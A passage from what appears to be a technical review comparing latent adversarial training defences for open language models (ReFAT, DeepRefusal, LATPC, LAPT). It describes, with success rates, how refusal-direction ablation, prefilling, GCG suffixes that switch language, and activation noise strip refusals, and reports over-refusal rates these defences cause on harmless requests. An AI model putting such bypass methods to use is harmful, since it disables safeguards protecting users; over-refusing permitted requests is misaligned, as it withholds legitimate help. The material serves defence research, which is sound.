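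It is hard to know how much of this is due to the method, because Brugere and colleagues were proposing a rival defence and ran every competitor with its published default settings. When they tuned the settings of several methods, most scores improved, some of them by a lot. Their ReFAT models did not over-refuse, unlike those of Merchan and colleagues, so the two retrained versions evidently differ from each other as well as from the original. The prefilling result is still surprising, because a model that has learned to refuse after a cheerful opening should cope well when an attacker writes the opening, though Yu and colleagues never tested prefilling.

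Brugere and colleagues give a general reason to doubt ReFAT. It teaches the model to keep refusing without the direction, but leaves harmful and harmless requests just as easy to tell apart in the activations, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from the trained model. Measurements by Merchan and colleagues fit this account. A linear probe on the activations of their ReFAT model recognised harmful requests with 99.3% accuracy, within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy before training. Some such signal has to remain, or the model could not refuse only harmful requests.

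### Failures in other languages and in slang

Yu and colleagues also examined GCG prompts that still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama, and printed two of them. One asked for code to get around a web application's security filters, followed by a jumble of tokens that included "italiano only". The model apologised in Italian and then began to write the code. The other asked how to exploit a known flaw in Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server, and its suffix contained the words "mundane Indonesian speech". The model answered in slangy English and ended one sentence with "bro".

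Their explanation is that these prompts are linguistically far from the Alpaca instructions used as the harmless prompts when computing the direction. A difference in means captures only what differs between the two sets of prompts. If both sets are ordinary written English, the resulting vector carries no information about what refusal looks like in Italian or in slang, so removing it during training does not prepare the model for either.

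Two examples are weak evidence, and the paper does not report how many failures fit the pattern. The fine-tuning data could be as responsible as the direction if it contained few refusals of prompts outside standard English. Measuring the refusal component on the failed prompts would help to separate these explanations, but the group did not report that measurement. A level typical of harmful prompts would mean that GCG had bypassed refusal without involving the direction. The group suggested computing the direction from instructions with more varied language and meaning, but left this for future work.

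## Removing the refusal direction at random layers and tokens: DeepRefusal

Like ReFAT, DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Yuanbo Xie and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced it in September 2025 in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They pick one direction before training and keep it fixed, whereas ReFAT recomputes a direction for each layer every four steps. They delete the direction at random layers and tokens, and also train the model to refuse even after its answer has begun to comply.

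The last addition addresses a known weakness of safety training. When a model refuses, it usually does so within about the first 20 tokens of its answer, and ordinary training teaches it little about refusing later. When Xie and colleagues wrote harmful openings for the answers to 100 AdvBench requests, the models complied more often with longer openings.

### The training procedure

DeepRefusal uses the same unit vector r̂ at every layer, the direction that does best in the addition and removal tests of Arditi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, but the recomputed direction was unstable and had trouble passing both tests.

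Two random draws decide where the ablation happens. For each layer l, Q_l is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For each token t in that layer, M_l,t is drawn the same way. The activation then becomes

h′ = h − Q_l · M_l,t · r̂r̂ᵀh

The component is removed only if both draws come up 1, which happens with probability p², or a quarter of the time at the recommended p = 0.5. A request and answer totaling 60 tokens in a 32-layer model have 1,920 positions, and about 480 of them lose the component. About half of the layers are unaffected. The algorithm applies the same procedure to the residual stream and to the outputs of the attention step and the MLP. Ablating the residual stream deletes everything that earlier layers have added along r̂, while ablating an attention output deletes only what that step would have added.

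This adversary is in some ways weaker than complete ablation. Counting only the residual-stream deletions, a component written along r̂ lasts three more layers on average before the next deletion, and later layers can write it again. The gradient along r̂ also still flows wherever the random draw leaves the activations unchanged. The model could therefore lower its loss by writing along r̂ more often, without learning another way to refuse. At p = 0.5, the model practically never trains against deletion at every layer, which is what an attacker would use, so any resistance to that attack has to generalise from partial deletions.

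For the examples with harmful openings, Xie and colleagues take a harmful request, add the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and train the model to continue with a refusal. They adopted this exercise from earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The loss is

L = −α · E[log P(refusal | harmful request, harmful opening)] − (1 − α) · E[log P(answer | request)]

with α = 0.2. The second term covers the ordinary examples, in which harmful requests get refusals and harmless ones get helpful answers. As printed, the random ablation applies to both terms, and so to harmless requests too, which ReFAT leaves untouched.

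The data consist of 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations, and 500 examples from XSTest and OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training one model with LoRA took about 45 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

### Results on four models

Xie and colleagues tested on 500 harmful requests, except for GCG, where they used 100. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after DeepRefusal. In the last two rows, the attacker ablates a direction extracted from either the original model or the model under attack. For Mistral, the "original" direction comes from a refusal-trained version.

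| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 36.7 → 0.0 | 4.2 → 0.0 |
| Human-written | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| GCG | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
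| Ablation, original direction | 92.5 → 0.4 | 90.4 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 1.3 |
| Ablation, new direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | – | 78.9 → 0.0 |

DeepRefusal's training imitates prefilling and ablation, so results for the other attacks are better evidence of transfer. CodeAttack uses programming tasks that look nothing like the training examples, yet its success rate on Llama 3 falls from 87.1% to 0.2%. The abstract reports an overall reduction of about 95%, but the defense has two weak spots that this figure doesn't show.

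CodeAttack still succeeds 73.5% of the time against Mistral trained with DeepRefusal, only slightly less than after plain refusal training (77.5%). Circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output, reduced the rate to 15.4%. Xie and colleagues don't explain this result. The DeepRefusal version of Mistral also refused only 8.5% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the lowest rate in the study, so it may have learned to refuse a narrower range of requests.

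On Llama 2, attacks using the original direction no longer succeed, but attacks using a newly extracted one succeed on 36.9% of requests. Training evidently moved part of the refusal onto another direction that the attacker could find in the same way. Testing only the original direction would have made the defence look completely successful, the kind of misleading result that *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a different defence for open models, warns about. There is no result for Mistral on this test.

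Xie and colleagues also tested directions built in other ways, but only on Llama 3. One was the normal vector of a classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless activations. Attacks using it succeeded 66.9% of the time without DeepRefusal and 1.3% with it. Two constructions from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reached 90.6% and 46.8% without DeepRefusal, and both fell to 0.0% with it. Running these attacks on Llama 2, where an ordinary difference in means already succeeded, would have been more informative.

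A separate test used 440 harmful requests, each translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Without the defence, Llama 3 complied with 20% to 29% of them across languages; with it, Llama 3 complied with less than 1%. The other defended models complied with 0% to 5.9%. Mistral's rate in French, for instance, fell from 57.3% to 4.6%. This is encouraging after ReFAT's failures in Italian and in slang, and it fits the earlier finding, cited in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), that the refusal direction carries over between languages. But ReFAT failed on optimised GCG prompts that switched the language, which is a harder test than a translated request. The test also had no refusal-trained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ablation.

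### What each part contributes

DeepRefusal combines random ablation with harmful openings, so its results alone can't show the effect of ablation. Xie and colleagues also ran component tests on Llama 3, which together with their refusal-training baselines cover all four combinations of the two components. The figures are attack success rates in percent, and the ablation column uses a newly extracted direction.

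| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 58.8 | 62.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| With harmful openings | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| With random ablation | 5.2 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| With both | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Training on harmful openings, which imitates prefilling, stops that attack but does almost nothing against ablation, and training with random ablation does the reverse. The protection against CodeAttack comes mainly from random ablation, which is the clearest sign here that robustness to a guided adversary transfers to an unseen attack.

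Defending against GCG takes both parts of the training. With either part alone, GCG succeeds on half of the requests, twice its rate on the untrained model (24.0%), because refusal training had made this model easier to attack with GCG. Both parts may be needed because GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". If the suffix also weakens the refusal direction, as Yu and colleagues found, the model has to recover from a compliant opening with its usual refusal signal suppressed, and only the combined training prepares it for that. The difference is too large to be explained by GCG's random starting point. Over three seeds, GCG's success rate averaged 50.0% against the model trained on openings alone and 3.0% against full DeepRefusal.

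Brugere and colleagues added a similar training term to ReFAT and found some support for the role of the openings. On Qwen2.5 7B, the term cut ReFAT's harm score under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, which is still higher than the undefended model's 0.101.

### The cost in over-refusal

Raising p makes the model safer but less useful. The next table shows the effect on Llama 3. Every row uses harmful openings. Over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless requests that the model refused, with half the requests taken from XSTest and half from OR-Bench.

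| p | Positions ablated | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, new direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

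Deleting the component at only 1% of positions during training reduces CodeAttack's success rate from 46.7% to 14.0%, but resisting ablation requires much more frequent deletion. At p = 0.3, ablating the original direction works in only 11.1% of cases, while ablating a new one works in 73.5%, about as often as with no ablation in training. As on Llama 2, refusal has moved without becoming harder to remove. Somewhere between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, ablating the new direction abruptly stops working too. Xie and colleagues do not explain this change. Perhaps the model can rely on one substitute direction while deletions are rare, but has to spread its refusal more widely once they are common.

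Over-refusal rises from 20.0% at p = 0 to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1, so the ablation adds 8.5 percentage points at the recommended setting of p = 0.5. Refusal training without openings produced 39.5%, so DeepRefusal's rate is not unusually high. Xie and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly increase over-refusal, but they give no figure for the untrained model as a baseline. The test questions also came from the same two collections as the 500 training examples meant to prevent over-refusal, although the test questions and training examples did not overlap.

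DeepRefusal had little effect on Llama 3's general knowledge, with its MMLU score going from 63.8 to 63.6. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 72.4. Conversation quality fell more sharply, from 6.89 to 5.94 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.27 after refusal training alone. Xie and colleagues report a much lower GSM8K score of 42.84 under circuit breakers. However, that figure and the MMLU score beside it are identical to those they report for circuit breakers on Mistral, so they are probably a copying error.

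### Fixed or recomputed directions

Xie and colleagues also trained a variant of DeepRefusal that recomputes the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. Attacks that ablated a newly extracted direction succeeded against this variant in 75.8% of cases, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same base model.

The results conflict partly because the two attacks differ in strength, although they share a name. Yu and colleagues remove each layer's own difference in means, without testing whether it controls refusal, and then add back the average for harmless prompts. Xie and colleagues take the single vector that passed such tests and delete it outright at every layer. On the untrained Llama 3, the first attack succeeds in 53.3% of cases and the second in 92.5%. Each group also attacked an LAT version of Llama 3, with success rates of 45.0% and 91.0% respectively.

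A more lenient judge probably doesn't explain the difference, because without any attack the untrained model complied with more requests in the ReFAT experiments (10.4%) than in those of Xie and colleagues (2.4%). Coalson and Hong, who also scan layers and tokens for the most effective vector, got 92.0% with plain ablation. Deleting the component altogether evidently stops Llama 3 from refusing if the direction is well chosen, though Yu and colleagues were concerned that it might not.

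A model could therefore pass ReFAT's test and fail this one. ReFAT trains against untested, layer-by-layer vectors and is then evaluated with an attack built from the same kind of vector. But the strength of the attack does not fully explain the difference in results. In the ReFAT experiments, adding ablation to refusal training cut the attack's success rate from 50.8% to 10.4%. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time against the recomputed variant and 77.7% of the time against training on harmful openings without ablation, so adding the recomputed ablation made almost no difference.

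The variant is also puzzlingly weak against prefilling, which broke it in 76.2% of cases, although training with harmful openings alone had reduced that figure to 3.0%. Either this variant was trained without the openings, or the moving direction somehow undid their effect. Without the openings, it would resemble ReFAT more closely, and its GCG result of 14.0% is close to ReFAT's 13.3%. The two papers' results would then be consistent on GCG and conflict only on ablation. ReFAT would still differ in that it removes the direction throughout the last three quarters of the layers, trains on more than twice as many harmful requests and uses larger LoRA matrices.

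Another variant, which hints at what went wrong, kept the openings but used a separate direction for each layer. Ablating a newly extracted direction broke it in 77.4% of cases, almost exactly the rate with no ablation in training. Some of the per-layer directions may not control refusal. Deleting such a direction leaves the model refusing as before, so the loss stays low and the model learns little. DeepRefusal selects its direction using tests that ensure deleting it substantially weakens refusal, at least at the start of training. The advantage of the fixed direction may come more from this selection than from its being fixed.

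Recomputing the direction could also fail because the model can go back to an older direction if training attacks only the newest one. Coalson and Hong saw something similar in ten rounds of their repeated ablation training on Llama 3. When each round ablated only the latest direction, deleting all ten directions together raised the final model's attack success rate from 0% to 97%. When each round also kept the earlier directions deleted, the same test raised it to only 1%. DeepRefusal avoids the problem of the model returning to an older direction, but it doesn't stop the model from settling on a new, equally fragile one, as seems to have happened on Llama 2.

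Other work also supports the weak results for recomputed directions. Across the eight models that Brugere and colleagues tested, ReFAT's average harm score under ablation was 0.643, compared with 0.455 for no defence. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. Running the stronger attack on the original ReFAT models, or the weaker one on the recomputed variant, would be a decisive test.

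### Independent tests from 2026

Coalson and Hong ran the most extensive independent test of DeepRefusal, using it as the main competitor to their own method. They ran six jailbreaks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written templates, persuasive rewordings, and FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request. They optimised the first three against each defended model. For ablation, they used both a difference-in-means direction and one found by gradient descent. The table gives percentages before and after DeepRefusal. The last column is the share of 50 harmless XSTest questions that the model answered, where higher is better.

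| Model | Average of six jailbreaks | Ablation, difference in means | Ablation, optimised direction | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 → 1.9 | 66.5 → 1.0 | 63.5 → 2.5 | 72 → 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 → 1.8 | 92.0 → 16.0 | 93.0 → 37.5 | 98 → 70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 → 2.5 | 91.0 → 0.0 | 93.0 → 22.0 | 98 → 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 → 7.4 | 60.0 → 9.0 | 44.0 → 6.5 | 100 → 62 |
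| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 → 2.7 | – | – | 94 → 72 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46.0 → 0.7 | – | – | 94 → 38 |

DeepRefusal still protects well against jailbreaks, including on model families that Xie and colleagues had not tried. The main exception is PAIR, which they had not tested either. On Gemma 2 9B, DeepRefusal lowered PAIR's success rate only from 32.0% to 26.0%. Coalson and Hong also ran Best-of-N, which tries up to 7,200 versions of a request with scrambled and recapitalised characters until one works. DeepRefusal reduced its success rate from 98% to 24% on Llama 2 and from 82% to 8% on Gemma 2 2B.

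The ablation results agree less well with the original paper. Llama 2 was the least resistant model there, at 36.9%, but reaches 1.0% here. Llama 3 rises from 0.2% to 16.0%, or to 37.5% with the optimised direction. The original paper's own results for the p = 0.5 model also differ, with 3.3% in the sweep and 0.2% in the main table. DeepRefusal's resistance to ablation seems to vary considerably between training runs, but neither group reports repeated runs that would show by how much. The 37.5% is also well above the near-zero rates that Xie and colleagues found for other kinds of direction. They do not say whether they recomputed those directions on the defended model, and a direction optimised against that model should be harder to resist.

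Over-refusal looks worse in this test than in the original. On average over the first five models, DeepRefusal reduced the share of XSTest questions answered from about 92% to 60%. Llama 3's MT-Bench score, which measures conversation quality, fell by similar amounts in both tests, 0.9 points here and 0.95 in the original.

These experiments also differ from the component tests on how well training with harmful openings alone protects Llama 3. Ablating the difference in means succeeded in only 2.0% of cases against Coalson and Hong's model, a lower rate than against DeepRefusal, but in 77.7% against the corresponding model of Xie and colleagues. However, Coalson and Hong's model answered only 26% of the XSTest questions. A model that refuses nearly everything suspicious will also refuse under ablation, so this result is weak evidence that training with openings can replace training with ablation.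 On Gemma 2 9B, where training with openings caused no extra over-refusal, ablation still succeeded in 42.5% of cases.

The comparison with LAT more directly contrasts guided and unguided adversaries. Averaged over five models and six jailbreaks, LAT had a slightly lower attack success rate (2.1%) than DeepRefusal (3.3%), with about the same over-refusal. Under ablation, DeepRefusal had the lower attack success rate, about 12% compared with 22% for LAT, averaged over four models and both kinds of direction. DeepRefusal needs one forward and one backward pass per training step, while LAT needs eleven of each. On this evidence, guidance greatly reduces the compute needed for training and improves resistance to ablation, the attack it imitates, but doesn't improve protection against jailbreak prompts.

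Brugere and colleagues describe DeepRefusal but leave it out of their benchmark, so they did not test it against their broader set of weight-editing attacks. Young points out that defences built around an estimated direction may be less effective against removal methods that don't estimate one. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, now the default in the abliteration tool Heretic, is one such method. It optimises a change to each targeted weight matrix so that the outputs for harmful prompts move towards those for harmless ones. Young tested it on ordinary model releases, not on models trained with DeepRefusal.

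## Choosing which dimensions and layers to attack: LATPC and LAPT

DeepRefusal deletes the whole refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Two other methods from 2025, LATPC and LAPT, are more selective. LATPC attacks only the dimensions of the refusal direction in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests varies least. LAPT adds random noise instead of using the refusal direction, but only at layers where noise has already made a model comply with harmful requests.

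### Narrowing the refusal direction

In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise ReFAT for treating every dimension of the activations (one of the thousands of numbers in a token's vector) as equally relevant to safety. Their method, LATPC, tries to identify the relevant dimensions.

At each training step, they sample 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and pair them up. For pair i, they subtract the harmless activation from the harmful one at the last token, which gives a difference Dᵢ. The average of these differences is the usual difference in means, r. They also compute how much each dimension k varies from pair to pair:

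rₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢₖ  and  vₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Dᵢₖ − rₖ)²

A mask m contains a 1 for the 30% of dimensions with the lowest variance and a 0 for the rest. The adversary then replaces h with

h′ = h − λ (m ⊙ r)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and λ, the strength of the attack, is 0.6.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and three pairs give the differences (2, 0.2, 6), (3, 0.3, −2) and (1, 0.1, 2). Their mean is r = (2, 0.2, 2), and the variances are about 0.67, 0.007 and 10.7. The first and third dimensions have the same average gap, but the third varies far more between pairs and changes sign. If the mask keeps two dimensions, it is (1, 1, 0), and the adversary subtracts 0.6 × (2, 0.2, 0) = (1.2, 0.12, 0). An activation of (3, 1, 4) becomes (1.8, 0.88, 4).

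The example also shows a problem with the rule. The second dimension would be chosen first because it has by far the lowest variance, yet it barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Low variance can mean that the signal is reliable, but it can also mean that the dimension changes little from one request to another. If the pairing is random, as it appears to be, the variance of the difference is the variance among harmful requests plus the variance among harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the gap between the two groups. Dividing the squared gap by the variance would come closer to what Yi and colleagues want. Their paper also contradicts itself, because a later passage describes the method as choosing the dimensions with the *highest* variability.

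The resulting attack is mild. Subtracting all of r closes the whole average gap between harmful and harmless requests, while one masked subtraction would close 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of it if the squared length of r were spread evenly over the dimensions. LATPC attacks Llama 3 8B at only four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30). Yi and colleagues took these layers from targeted LAT instead of measuring which layers matter.

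They also varied the size of the mask. Robustness improved as the mask kept more dimensions, up to about 80%, and then got worse. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that safety-relevant features occupy a limited part of the activation space, because the best mask discarded only the noisiest fifth of the dimensions. Raising λ too far made the models' answers less fluent, which may be one reason for the cautious settings.

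### Correcting harmless requests that look harmful

The rest of the training resembles ReFAT, with 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 128 from OR-Bench to limit over-refusal. The trained models still refused far too much. On 130 OR-Bench questions, over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 52.3% for Llama 3 8B, from 13.1% to 48.5% for Gemma 7B, and from 22.5% to 83.1% for Mistral 7B.

To find out why, Yi and colleagues plotted Llama's activations along their two main axes of variation. Before adversarial training, harmless requests that look harmful clustered with the other harmless requests. Afterwards, they sat between the harmless and harmful clusters. A two-dimensional plot can't establish the cause, but one would expect this side effect. The adversary pushes harmful requests towards the harmless cluster and the model is trained to refuse them there, so it also learns to refuse harmless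 requests nearby.

LATPC tries to undo this while the model is running. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability P that a request is a harmless one that looks harmful, as opposed to an ordinary harmless request:

P(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

If P exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, the correction moves h the shortest distance that brings P down to P₀:

h′ = h + δ w/‖w‖, with δ = (logit(P₀) − w · h − b) / ‖w‖

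For example, if ‖w‖ = 2 and the score w · h + b is 3, the corresponding probability is about 95%. If P₀ is 1%, logit(P₀) is −4.6, so δ = (−4.6 − 3)/2 = −3.8, and the correction moves the activation 3.8 units in the direction opposite to w. The classifiers reached nearly 90% accuracy. Switching off the correction at any single layer made little difference.

With the correction, over-refusal fell from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral and from 48.5% to 33.1% on Gemma. The figure for Llama is uncertain because it is 26.2% in the main results but 36.2% in the component test. Yi and colleagues also report a reduction of 16.1 points from 52.3%, which matches the higher figure. In the abstract of the January 2026 journal version, they repeat the lower figure and present it as an improvement on the 29.2% of the best earlier adversarial training. If 36.2% is correct, LATPC over-refuses more than ReFAT on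 Llama.

Yi and colleagues write that the correction leaves truly harmful requests alone, but nothing in the formula ensures that. The classifier trains only on two kinds of harmless request. Harmful requests presumably look even less like ordinary harmless ones, so the classifier should flag them too, and the correction would then push them towards the harmless cluster, much as a jailbreak does. With the correction, the strongest jailbreak's success rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4% on Mistral but fell from 67.9% to 13.8% on Llama. The paper gives no convincing reason for the difference.

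### LATPC compared with other defences

The tests used five jailbreaks: GCG, PAIR, human-written prompts, GPTFUZZER (which automatically varies human-written templates) and a random search for tokens to put into a prompt template. The last is listed in the table as "random search" because its original name, Adaptive Attack, could be confused with adaptive attacks in general. The figures are percentages for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests. SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers, while VPT and DRO optimise a safety prompt.

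| Defence | Random search | PAIR | GCG | GPTFUZZER | Human-written | No attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 62.4 | 20.8 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 87.4 | 40.3 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 12.6 | 54.7 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| VPT | 30.8 | 45.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 30.0 |
| DRO | 29.6 | 21.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 37.7 |
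| LAT | 85.5 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 12.9 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 88.1 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 13.8 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| LATPC without correction | 67.9 | – | – | – | – | – | 52.3 |

Apart from a modest gain against PAIR, LATPC outperforms ReFAT only against random search, and on this model most of that gain comes from the correction rather than from adversarial training. The 13.8% figure is also doubtful, because an appendix that compares judges lists what appears to be the same test at 30.8%, and four other judges gave rates between 26.4% and 32.1%. The prompts found by random search may be brittle, since SmoothLLM, which involves no training, cut the attack's success rate from 91.8% to 12.6% by altering prompts at random. On AdvBench requests, however, no defence got the rate below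 61%, and LATPC's was 63%.

Targeted LAT, though unguided, did about as well as LATPC. Averaged over the five jailbreaks and plain requests, the two methods tied at 7.5% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, and LATPC was slightly ahead on AdvBench, with 15.5% against 16.8%. Targeted LAT refused more harmless requests than LATPC did with its correction. Without the correction, LATPC refused 52.3% of them, compared with 44.6% for targeted LAT.

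LATPC did better relative to ReFAT on the other models. On Mistral, the five jailbreaks succeeded an average of 25% of the time against LATPC and 57% against ReFAT. The averages were 10% and 14% on Gemma, and 42% and 53% on Qwen2 7B, where neither method worked well. But the version of ReFAT that Yi and colleagues tested didn't match the original's results. It reduced PAIR's success rate on Mistral only from 85.5% to 72.3%, whereas the original reduced it to 21.8%.

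It is therefore hard to say whether narrowing the direction helped. The cleanest comparison leaves out the correction, since ReFAT could have used it too. Without it, LATPC resisted the random search better than ReFAT on all three models with results, but refused roughly twice as many harmless requests. A model that refuses 83% of questions that only sound dangerous will naturally resist jailbreaks. The main tests also used only prompt-based attacks, because Yi and colleagues assume the attacker can't access the weights. LATPC recomputes its direction for each layer during training, a design that did badly under ablation in the DeepRefusal experiments.

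### Finding fragile layers with random noise

Layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT) grew out of an attack that Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They add random noise to the activations at one layer each time the model generates a token, then repeat the test at the next layer.

To measure the disturbance, they take the answer y that the model gave without noise, normally a refusal, and calculate how unlikely the noise has made it:

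NLL = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the NLL is 1.05. Noise that lowers each probability to 0.5 raises it to 6.9. An advantage of this measure is that the attack doesn't need a pre-written harmful answer as a target.

However, noise that reduces the model to gibberish also raises the NLL of a refusal, so a higher NLL doesn't necessarily mean that the model will give a harmful answer. To choose the layers, Gu and colleagues therefore also let the model write its answer under noise, and a judge model, QwQ-32B, decides whether a safe answer has become unsafe. The fragile layers are those where this happens most often.

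The amount of noise matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues draw a vector δ of independent random numbers and rescale it so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the entries of the activation h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

The model then continues from h + δ′. Without the rescaling, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers became incoherent. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from 886 to over 600,000. With the rescaling, it was 702. The rescaling made little difference on the Qwen models.

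These perturbations are large, although Gu and colleagues call them small. A vector with d entries, whose mean is μ and standard deviation is σ, has squared length d(μ² + σ²), so noise that matches the activation's mean and standard deviation also has the same length. A random vector is nearly at right angles to any given activation, so adding the noise to the activation h produces a vector about 1.41 times as long as h. The next layer first scales its input back to a standard length, which leaves roughly equal parts signal and noise, with the signal at 71% of its former strength.

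### How easily noise breaks safety

Gu and colleagues tested random noise at every layer of 12 open models, using 100 AdvBench requests. The noise broke safety at one or more layers for 89% of the requests on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and 96% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Without noise, both models almost never complied.

These figures count a request as broken if the attack works at any layer, which gives the attacker 28 tries on the Qwen model and 32 on the Llama model. If the layers were independent, a success rate of only 7.6% at each layer would produce Qwen's 89%, and 9.6% would produce Llama's 96%. The real averages must be higher because the successes overlap from layer to layer. At the single most vulnerable layer, noise succeeded on 45% of requests for Qwen and 41% for Llama. Those rates are a better guide to how fragile the models are, although they too come from choosing the best of many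 layers. In a separate check with three random seeds for the noise, the Llama rate was 42%, 56% and 65%.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 answers, better than GPT-4's 62%, but Gu and colleagues don't report how many of its errors were safe answers flagged as harmful. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, 81% of requests would be counted as successful attacks at one or more of 32 layers, even if the noise never caused a harmful answer. At a single layer, the same error rate would add at most 5 percentage points to the attack success rate.

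Even the single-layer rates are high compared with those from ordinary steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 points, though often by more than 30 when it was combined with a template jailbreak. The difference may be largely due to the size of the noise vector, which is as large as the activation itself. *Steering Externalities* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which random steering directions also broke safety.

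It is less clear why noise leads to compliance instead of nonsense. Its effect grew with the length of the answer, as each disturbed token influenced the ones after it. The noise might disrupt the first few words of the refusal, and the model then continues whatever it has begun, as it does under a prefilling attack.

### Patching the fragile layers

Gu and colleagues collected their successful attacks into a benchmark, ASABench, which has 4,862 cases from eight models. Each case includes a request and the layer where noise turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They used 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing.

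LAPT is simple. For each training case, it adds fresh rescaled noise at the recorded layer and trains the model to give its original answer anyway. This takes only 20 training steps. Afterwards, LAPT averages the new weights with the old ones:

θ = λ θ(trained) + (1 − λ) θ(original)

Here Gu and colleagues chose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 5 points of the original. The table gives percentages before and after LAPT, except for λ and the layer numbers. "Average" covers the most vulnerable layer and the nearest layers before and after it, to check that the training did not reduce vulnerability at only one layer.

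| Model | λ | Success at peak layer | Average | Peak layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 0.2 | 33 → 20 | 32 → 18 | 17 → 16 | 39 → 34 | 36 → 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.5 | 60 → 28 | 57 → 22 | 9 → 7 | 76 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 0.3 | 44 → 25 | 42 → 23 | 27 → 14 | 65 → 62 | 78 → 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 36 → 13 | 29 → 9 | 14 → 19 | 91 → 87 | 84 → 84 |
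| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.2 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 19 | 23 → 15 | 41 → 50 | 68 → 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.1 | 35 → 30 | 35 → 28 | 17 → 14 | 82 → 79 | 78 → 78 |

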